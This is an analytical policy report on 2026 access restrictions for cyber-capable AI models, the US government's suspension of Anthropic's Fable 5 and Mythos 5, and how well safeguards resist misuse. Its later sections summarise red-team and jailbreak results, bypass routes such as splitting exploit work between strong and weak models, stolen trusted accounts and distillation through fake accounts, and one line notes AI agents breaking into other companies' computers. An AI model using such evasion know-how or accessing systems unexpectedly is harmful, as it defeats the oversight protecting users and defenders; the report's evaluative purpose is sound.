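OpenAI and Anthropic shared their discoveries with the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when, but their statement does not mention any exchange of findings between the two companies. They published the statement three days after an announcement by the US National Security Agency, which had warned of a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* (2026).

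Both companies plan to move their own systems to *post-quantum cryptography* in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. These methods are designed to withstand quantum computers, and they use different mathematics that does not have the same weaknesses. Apple, Google, Oracle, Cloudflare and others joined the two companies in calling for faster adoption. This wider coalition aims to replace old encryption, and not all of its members promised to restrict their models.

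This is the clearest case so far of the two leading rivals publicly restricting the same capability at the same time, which gives customers no reason to switch between them. But outsiders cannot check whether the new safeguards work, and the companies pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. Defenders also get much less than they did from Glasswing, because they receive advice to switch to the new standards rather than a model they can use to examine their own systems, as Glasswing's partners could.

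### Why OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies converged

In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview. But OpenAI limited access to its GPT-5.4-Cyber the same month, and later to GPT-5.5-Cyber and the first release of GPT-6 Astra.

This is less of a reversal than it looks, because OpenAI had opened Trusted Access for Cyber two months before Glasswing, and its published objection was to hand-picking defenders, not to checking who users were. Anthropic changed its approach at least as much when it moved from invitations to applications.

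There are three plausible explanations for why the policies became more alike. The companies may have coordinated them, one may have copied the other, or both may have responded to the same pressure from customers and governments. Each explanation leads to different expectations:

| | Cooperation | Imitation | Common pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| When policies change | Together, after the companies have been in contact | One company follows the other | Both change soon after the same outside event |
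| What the rules have in common | Thresholds and definitions | Distinctive features of the rival's programme | Whatever customers or officials insist on |
| What happens if the pressure eases | Each keeps its restrictions while the other does | Each drops its restrictions if the other does | Each may drop its restrictions even if the other does not |

The evidence that the companies cooperate on access policy itself is weak. They work together to rate jailbreaks and share information about threats, but they still define dangerous cyber capabilities differently, as their ratings of Astra and Mythos 5.1 showed. If they had coordinated their policies, they would probably have agreed first on what to restrict. Their safety frameworks have a similar structure, but this comes from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of public promises that other developers also made.

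Imitation fits some of the details better. Nine days after Glasswing began, OpenAI published *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), with its own list of 17 prominent participating organisations and an offer of $10 million in credits to security teams. Anthropic introduced separate tiers for defence and attack two months after OpenAI had named Daybreak Blue and Red. But security teams have long divided their work this way, so the companies could easily have arrived at the same tiers independently.

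The customers on OpenAI's list are also evidence that the two companies face common pressure. Five of the 17 organisations (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks) were also Glasswing launch partners. A bank that uses both companies' models can ask each for the same protections, so the companies can end up offering similar ones without talking to each other. Something similar may have happened with data retention. Each company announced a way to monitor misuse without holding customers' data, and the announcements came about a month apart, which left very little time for copying.

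The companies also had similar commercial reasons to restrict access. Axios observed that selective access let them sell their most capable models while keeping dangerous skills from the public, at a time when both were considering stock market listings. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described them as racing to list their shares and wrote that open hostility with the government could interfere with Anthropic's plans. Both companies also face voluntary US tests of hacking ability, which Stanciuc (2026) reported in August in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.

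Other developers responded to official pressure too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. But some of the frameworks lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits, so the pressure may have changed what companies wrote more than how well their controls worked.

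The convergence is also much less complete beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get past the safeguards of four leading models reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 each failed for less than $300. Google belongs to the Forum, took part in Glasswing and faces much the same government and many of the same customers, so evidently neither membership nor pressure from government and customers guarantees strong safeguards. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Google, because Gemini 3.1 was already one of the leading models at the start of the year, when developers had less reason to protect their models as heavily.

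On balance, common pressure best explains why both companies restricted their cyber models in 2026. Both also had to deal with dangerous models at about the same time, since GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests within weeks. Imitation probably influenced how they designed and presented their programmes. Cooperation explains the narrower projects, such as the jailbreak scale, much better than it explains the access policies.

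Dated internal documents would help to settle the question. They could show, for example, that OpenAI drafted its stricter tiers before it knew about Glasswing and so could not have copied them from it. The antitrust lawsuit that subscribers filed in September might reveal such documents if it gets far enough. It would also help to find a case where one developer banned a customer and the other then rejected the same customer because of a shared warning.

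So far, each company has had its own reasons for nearly every restriction it has imposed. The strongest evidence of cooperation would be a restriction that lost a developer customers. For example, if OpenAI began losing customers over a restriction but kept it because Anthropic had promised to do the same, cooperation would explain that choice much better than imitation or common pressure.

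## What happens when governments decide who gets access?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose nearly all of their 2026 restrictions themselves. In June, however, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic opposed the order but complied by switching both models off for everyone.

### The June suspension

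On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Project Glasswing partners. A person close to the company said Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government beforehand and received approval to release it, according to Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

Officials then learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and write an exploit for one of them.

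At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic said the same day that it was removing both models for all users, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

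Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after that. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organisations, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls.

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations, as Anthropic restored their accounts |
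| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations; other partners still waiting |

Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. In effect, the government accepted vetting as a protection before it accepted classifiers. That makes sense, because only a few known organisations could use Mythos 5, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5 and try to get around its safeguards.

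To restore access to Fable 5, Anthropic added the classifier that almost always blocked the Amazon technique, though it also raised more false alarms in ordinary coding. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after this change. Anthropic reported that they agreed both were extraordinarily strong, including the earlier safeguards that had led to the order.

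### The two accounts of the bypass

In the letter, Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, emphasised the bypass. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports his account that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Sacks said the bypass gave users a working cyber weapon and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

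Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company had found the same ability in other public models. It argued that no developer could yet prevent every bypass, so recalling a model over a narrow bypass would set a standard that would halt new releases across the industry.

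The public evidence supports Anthropic's view of how serious the bypass was. Weaker models later reproduced the reported results, and CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also says the abilities in the Amazon report were not cutting-edge. But on 12 June officials could not rule out that someone would extend the technique to something worse, which is a reasonable argument for pausing Fable 5 briefly. That argument does not explain why they also stopped Mythos 5, because Glasswing's partners were supposed to have its cyber capabilities and so did not need a bypass. Fear of foreign intelligence services could explain the wider order, but Lutnick's letter did not identify any military use that the models made possible.

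Many people suspected a political motive for the June order. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on comparable models. But two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). So officials were concerned about OpenAI's model too, although they gave Anthropic an order and only asked OpenAI.

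Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he declined to confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He also acknowledged that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not reviewed the decision, because this kind of letter does not require their review.

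### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an *"is informed" letter*, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence to export something. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation would need. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that these letters usually concern specific customers and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

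American law also recognises *deemed exports*. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States, the law can treat this as an export to that person's home country. This applies only if the company releases the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether a chat with Fable 5 counts as a release, because the user receives answers but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

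The government could reply that access is equivalent to release, because a rival with access could copy the model by distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover that version. It is hard to see, then, why the possibility of copying should make access to a model count as release.

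Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, that an answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a cyber weapon. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters did not work. He also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

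The order was also broader than its stated legal basis. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from certain countries, but the licence requirement applied to citizens of every foreign country, including close allies. One customer, a legal technology company, sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave the legal question unanswered.

### Why a nationality rule shut out everyone

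Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. If the payment company's engineer were a Canadian living in Chicago on a work visa, Anthropic could see that she connected from the United States and that an American company paid for her account. It could not tell from either fact that the June order barred her.

The order did not apply to permanent residents of the United States, so a Canadian with permanent residence could have kept using Fable 5. Anthropic would therefore have had to check immigration status as well as passports.

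Individual users were harder to identify when they reached the models through an API customer. If the payment company had built Fable 5 into a tool for its 300 developers, Anthropic might have seen only one credential for all of them. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check for foreign nationals who could reach the models indirectly, including through autonomous agents.

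A provider can enforce a rule about who may use a model only if it can verify the attribute on which the rule depends. Some attributes are much easier to verify than others:

| The rule depends on | What the provider can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of an approved organisation | The account | Someone may share or steal a login |
| Location | The internet address | Users can disguise it |
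| Nationality | Identity and residence documents | Slow, and customers' systems can hide individual users |
| Purpose | The application and the pattern of requests | Users can lie |

The 26 June letter cleared named organisations together with their foreign employees, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). This solved the problem because Anthropic then had to check only whether an account belonged to a listed organisation.

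The government could have begun with such a list for Mythos 5, since Anthropic already knew which organisations were using it. Fable 5 had no equivalent list. Anthropic might have kept the model running for people who proved they were American citizens or residents, but checking a large consumer base takes time and the order applied immediately.

### What customers lost

Most users could switch to Opus 4.8, but this was not always simple. If a company's software was set to adopt the newest Claude model automatically, it would have moved to Fable 5 on 9 June and lost access three days later. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their contracts and data rules before rerouting work to another model.

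Security teams lost time because of the suspension. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, said that defenders had limited time to prepare before attackers learned to use such models, and that the restriction left them even less. More than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives asked the administration to lift the ban, arguing that no real risk justified taking the best models away from defenders. Nobody has published a count of the repairs that the suspension delayed.

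The order may also have discouraged cooperation with the government. An anonymous legal expert asked why another developer would volunteer for testing if it thought the tests were inaccurate and could lead to a shutdown. Anthropic responded by cooperating more, promising officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to help test them, computing power, and prompt warnings about serious bypasses. It may have had little choice while trying to get its models back.

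### The executive order of 2 June

The government had set out a gentler approach ten days before the suspension. President Trump had planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity in May, but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington, according to Lawfare. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that the version he signed on 2 June shortened the voluntary review period from 90 days to 30. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, Fortune (2026) reported.

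The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process with three steps:

1. A developer asks whether a model it is building counts as a *covered frontier model*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability.
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
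3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order places the 30 days before release to the partners and sets no date for public release, although many news reports described the period as a review before public release. This is much like the staged release that Anthropic and OpenAI already practised, except that the government gets access first and has a say in who gets it second.

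The order also directs agencies to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. These organisations rarely have the staff or prominence to get on a developer's own list. A new clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, so that defenders do not all scan the same code.

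Participation is voluntary, and the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. When Lutnick demanded a licence ten days later, he relied on export law instead. In July, Kessler linked the two, telling Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's path. That threat makes the process voluntary mainly in name. Following it may not protect a developer either, since Anthropic had reportedly tested Fable 5 with officials and obtained their approval before the ban.

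### Who tests and who chooses

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models and safeguards. Kessler pointed to it when a member of Congress asked who had assessed the risks of Fable 5. Its job is technical, while the June order lets the NSA director designate a model and Lutnick used the Commerce Department's power to restrict one. By October, the centre's abbreviation was CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that one of its partners, Scale AI, had released DualChem, a test to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry.

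Outsiders can't easily check how officials make these decisions. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. There is good reason to keep some hacking tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them, but that reason doesn't apply to the rules about who decides, how quickly, and how a company can object. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that the public should have verifiable evidence for AI's high-stakes outputs, rather than having to accept them on faith in institutions.

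Officials also help choose individual users. They approved the organisations that got Mythos 5 back in June and the first partners for GPT-5.6, and they now review applicants for Anthropic's highest cybersecurity tier. They may know things a developer does not, for example that a foreign intelligence service controls an applicant. But a rejected applicant may not learn whether the developer or the government objected, or why.

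### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on supervising AI development. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord therefore leaves out two important gatekeepers, since both companies sell access to other developers' models through their clouds.

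The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has agreed to do:

- By 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

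There is no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could meet every deadline before anyone had audited anything.

The accord also has little to do with who gets access. The White House described the controls as a way to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That concerns how models behave, as when agents recently broke into other companies' computers. An auditor could check whether a developer vets its customers properly, but none of the published deadlines require it.

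The signatories did not rule out turning these steps into law. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and changes to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

### Access outside the United States

American developers had begun to share restricted models with allies before the suspension. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) described the situation on 3 June, the day after Anthropic announced its Glasswing expansion.

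| Recipient | Access by early June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Mythos Preview; it published an evaluation in April |
| European Union | An offer of Mythos from Anthropic, and a decision by OpenAI to give the European Commission its restricted cyber model |
| Financial Stability Board, which monitors global financial risks | A briefing from Anthropic, reportedly agreed in mid-May |
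| Foreign organisations among the roughly 150 new Glasswing partners | Places in the programme, announced on 2 June |

The EU's position was weak for its size. Britain had tested Mythos Preview in April, but in early June the EU had still only been offered access. Most other governments and central banks had nothing comparable, even though they rely on the same operating systems and browsers that Mythos Preview was finding flaws in. They could install the patches for those flaws, but they could not use the model to examine software that only they used.

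The 12 June order made no exception for allies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing the models had weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. American organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back, and in September Anthropic again limited the new Mythos 5.1 to US organisations. Foreign partners who had joined Glasswing in June therefore had good reason to doubt they would get the next version.

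Chatham House describes two choices for *middle powers*, countries that are influential but unlikely to build frontier models. They can align with the United States or China, offering data, energy or favourable treatment in exchange for access. Or they can work together by sharing information about threats, setting up cross-border response teams, and negotiating with developers as a bloc. Chatham House prefers the second, partly because alignment does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis, a warning that the June order confirmed nine days later.

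Others concluded that countries need their own AI. In India, *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* (Kohli, 2026) made this argument two days after the suspension. Training a frontier model is beyond most national budgets, but running one is much cheaper. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, which governments can run themselves, roughly matched Mythos 5 at network attacks. A government that runs its own copy does not have to worry about an order from Washington, but it still relies on a Chinese developer for the next version.

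### China's draft controls

China may restrict that supply too. On 16 October, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or APIs. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and open-source exports would have a simpler licensing process. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

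The American order of June restricted use of a model on Anthropic's servers, while the Chinese draft mainly restricts sending the technology abroad. The Chinese approach is easier to enforce, because a developer knows whether it is installing a model in a foreign data centre but may not know the nationality of someone typing into a website. But a draft that leaves out remote access would do little to stop a foreigner from misusing a hosted Chinese model.

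The proposal is not yet final. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The two governments also agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. It could help them warn each other about an attack, but it does not commit either country to restrict the same capabilities.

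### Should governments or developers decide?

The best argument for public authority is that a developer earns money from releasing a model but does not bear most of the harm the model could do to outsiders. Anthropic seems to have been right when it found that the June bypass was minor, but it would have had the same incentive to say so if the bypass had been serious. A government can also apply one rule to every developer, so that none loses customers by being careful.

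Developers, on the other hand, know their models better than officials do and can change a classifier or close an account within days. Officials who approve individual releases can reward their friends. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, warned that companies would start "competing for political favors" instead of building better products. But leaving everything to developers does not remove favouritism. When Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners, the organisations it left out had no right of appeal either.

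Much of the disagreement is about procedure. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Days before the ban, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed such a power, guided by outside assessments and with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the standards and the process. Christopher Padilla, an export-control official under George W. Bush, criticised the episode as ad hoc policymaking. Members of both parties questioned Kessler about his bureau's approach, and he replied that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security.

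A House bill from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the Department of Homeland Security legal authority to order a developer to slow or shut down a frontier model after a catastrophic incident, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Because the power would begin only after a catastrophe, it could not prevent the first one. It would also hardly have applied in June, when nobody had reported any harm.

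A better division of responsibility would let the government set capability thresholds and, under published evidence standards, suspend a model before a disaster. Developers would handle accounts and classifiers, because they know what their systems can verify. Any suspension should expire quickly unless officials justify it in writing to a court or another independent body, using secret evidence if necessary. This process need not be slow, since by the evening of 12 June Anthropic had reviewed what it believed was the Amazon report and found that GPT-5.5, which remained on sale, had the same level of ability.

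## How well do the controls keep misusers out?

A misuser who wants a restricted capability can try to get past the public safeguards, use an approved person's account, copy the capability into another model, or find a model with weaker controls. Developers publish far more test results about the first route than about the others in their system cards.

### Getting past the safeguards

Anthropic's main tests of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards used tasks such as writing ransomware, exploiting flaws and taking over a target system. The older models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete these tasks, so if an attacker couldn't get Fable 5 to do them, the safeguards were probably the reason. Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

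The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 undisguised attempts at ExploitBench, the test of turning known browser flaws into attacks. They flagged them after 27 turns on average, so Fable 5 could often do some of the work first. The table shows the results when testers tried to get around the safeguards.

| Test | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty, about 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak; two that each worked on a single task | Used Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards |
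| Private bug bounty, 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak | Few attempts, by people Anthropic had verified |
| AISI, a few hours and then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions and sometimes several steps of an attack; no reliable way to complete a long one | Interim results from a short test |
| Trajectory Labs, two efforts of about five days each | An exploit for a Firefox flaw and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak | Mostly used Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards |
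| 10a Labs, about 20 hours | No working ransomware | One task, established techniques |
| An unnamed partner, 30 public jailbreak techniques | Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful cyber requests | Single requests only |
| Anthropic's automated attacker, up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 | Short tasks, some of them very simple |

Anthropic's launch announcement described the bug bounty as more than 1,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. According to the system card, those hours went into the public competition, in which people attacked Opus 4.8, whose safeguards used the same classifier as Fable 5's but a different probe. Participants also could not automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, although a criminal with an API account could do both.

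The private competition did test Fable 5, but 2,000 failed attempts cannot rule out a rare success. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 0 successes in 2,000 would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a chance of up to about 3/2,000, or 0.15%. At that rate, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9985¹⁰⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures, but Anthropic might close the account long before the thousandth attempt.

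AISI's results are the most worrying in the table, because its testers needed only a few hours to get answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. They were still testing when Fable 5 came out, and thought a modified approach might let them complete long attacks too.

The safeguards on GPT-5.5 had done worse than those on Fable 5, which were only partly bypassed. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that AISI found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks. Digital Today reported that this took about six hours. AISI cautioned against comparing its times for Fable 5 with those for other models, because it had to adapt its methods.

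Some testers outside Anthropic's programme found more gaps. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reported that 11 previously known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The June suspension cut this testing short, so 11 is a minimum. This result does not necessarily contradict the partner's result of zero, which covered only cyber requests.

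People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have achieved one shortly after the launch, and that Anthropic said it was not real. Fallback makes such disputes more likely, since a tester may mistake the weaker model's answer for a successful jailbreak of the stronger one.

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried to reduce this problem by having three other AI models vote on every apparent success. It covered 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Both models resisted most attacks, and fixed disguises for the requests almost never worked. Most successes came from automated attackers that adjusted their approach after each failure. A test with a fixed list of public techniques, like the partner's, is therefore little evidence of how well a model would resist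 a persistent attacker.

### Newer models

Before Fable 5.1's September release, Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing the model and sent it more than 6,500 requests. Anthropic reports that the testers never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, however, they got one by combining harmless-looking material from Fable 5.1 with the work of a weaker model. The requests to Fable 5.1 never revealed the target or the overall aim, and each was of a kind that Anthropic allows. To stop this, Anthropic would have to block a lot of ordinary programming.

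Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as well as Fable 5.1. If so, the testers gained nothing dangerous from using it, but this is an expectation, not a test result.

Other testers got less. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts without getting anything it could use as a weapon. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan got useful answers to 2 of 100 dual-use questions and to none of 100 harmful ones. Anthropic concluded that it had no evidence of a critical jailbreak. Less serious jailbreaks could still exist, because a jailbreak is critical only if it is easy to find and use and works across many tasks.

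Anthropic considers the safeguards on Fable 5.2, its November model, as robust as before, although they block far fewer requests. The tests of Fable 5.1 cannot confirm this because the safeguards have changed since. A successful bypass would also give a misuser a more capable model. Anthropic reports that the unrestricted model's score on CyScenarioBench, which tests long attacks, rose from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 to 76.3% for Mythos 5.2.

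OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with and without its outer safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that without them, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison probably exaggerates the improvement in everyday use, because OpenAI's attacker models had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model it had not used in training.

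The other 8.5% of requests would still have to get past the monitors outside the model. Suppose those monitors miss 5% of harmful requests. If the two layers fail independently, about 0.4% of requests (8.5% × 5%) get through. If every request that the monitors miss also gets past the model, 5% get through. For biology, OpenAI trains the two layers separately to make such shared failures less likely.

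OpenAI also attacked the complete system. One part of its automated search used an estimated 200,000 hours on A100-class chips. The search found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private testing firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, even though they could see which layer had blocked each request. OpenAI's summary does not give the hours the firms spent, so it is hard to tell how strong this evidence is.

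The biology safeguards let more harmful requests through. An outside tester, SecureBio, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also answered fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Among the 17.1% of harmful requests that Astra did not refuse, some answers give much less help than others.

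The safeguards on the newest models stop most people who try a few known techniques. Experts can need days of work to get past them, but the safeguards cannot be relied on to keep a determined expert out permanently, so the developer has to notice the attempts and respond in time. OpenAI can watch a suspicious account more closely, apply stricter limits or ban it. If the misuser reaches the model through another company's app, OpenAI can act against that user alone, provided the company labels each user's traffic.

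Developers can also fix a hosted model for all users at once. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that, less than three weeks after the June suspension, Anthropic had a classifier in place against the bypass that led to it. Such a fix prevents most further use of a technique, but only after someone has reported or detected the technique.

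### Using an approved account

None of these tests measures what happens when the wrong person has valid access. That person might steal a login, lie on an application, or work for an approved organisation as an employee or contractor. The threats OpenAI plans for include stolen trusted identities and use outside an approved purpose.

How much a misuser gains depends on the tier. OpenAI measured how often Astra completed different kinds of security work with standard access and with Daybreak Blue, the lower of its two trusted tiers:

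| Type of request | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks | 7.4% | 76.9% |

On the separate test of advanced requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with Blue. A thief with a Blue account would therefore find most advanced work blocked, but could still learn whether a flaw was exploitable and get a working demonstration. This makes Blue accounts more attractive to criminals than the advanced test alone suggests.

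Controls that stop one kind of misuser may do nothing about another. Phishing-resistant login makes accounts harder to steal, but it would not stop a dishonest employee or an applicant approved on forged papers, because both would have valid security keys of their own. Background checks may catch some dishonest employees, but they are less useful against a contractor if the approved company has checked the contractor's firm and not the person the firm sends.

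Vetting can stop misusers who have no convincing documents or are afraid to reveal who they are. It mainly delays well-funded groups, which can set up a real company and wait until it is old enough to apply. Once a developer detects misuse, it can close the account, but it cannot take back an exploit the model has already written.

Developers could test their vetting much as they test their classifiers. They could hire people to apply with false documents or try to take over approved accounts, then publish how many succeeded. The earlier example assumed that vetting keeps out 90% of malicious users, and a test like this could replace that assumption with a measurement.

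### Copying the capability

A rival can distil a model without sending it any harmful requests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it had already identified large-scale attempts to extract Claude's abilities and use them to train competing models in authoritarian countries. Fable 5 redirects requests that look like part of such an attempt to Opus 4.8, so the rival gets the weaker model's answers.

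These requests are hard to recognise. Suppose a rival wants 20 million answers and opens 20,000 accounts under false names. Each account needs only 1,000 answers, or 20 a day for 50 days, which is normal use for a programmer. The developer has to notice what the accounts have in common, such as similar prompts or shared payment details. If it discovers the campaign halfway through and closes every account, the rival still keeps 10 million answers.

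Identity checks would make this more expensive, because the rival would need thousands of convincing identities instead of thousands of email addresses. But developers would also have to check all their ordinary customers.

The cyber safeguards also make it harder for rivals to copy the restricted hacking skill. Anyone who asks Fable 5 for exploits gets answers from Opus 4.8, which is much worse at writing them. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 completed 40% of the measured steps towards full exploits, while Mythos 5 completed 78%. To copy the restricted skill directly, a rival would need an approved account or a reliable jailbreak. However, it could copy Fable 5's unrestricted general programming skill and then train its own model for hacking.

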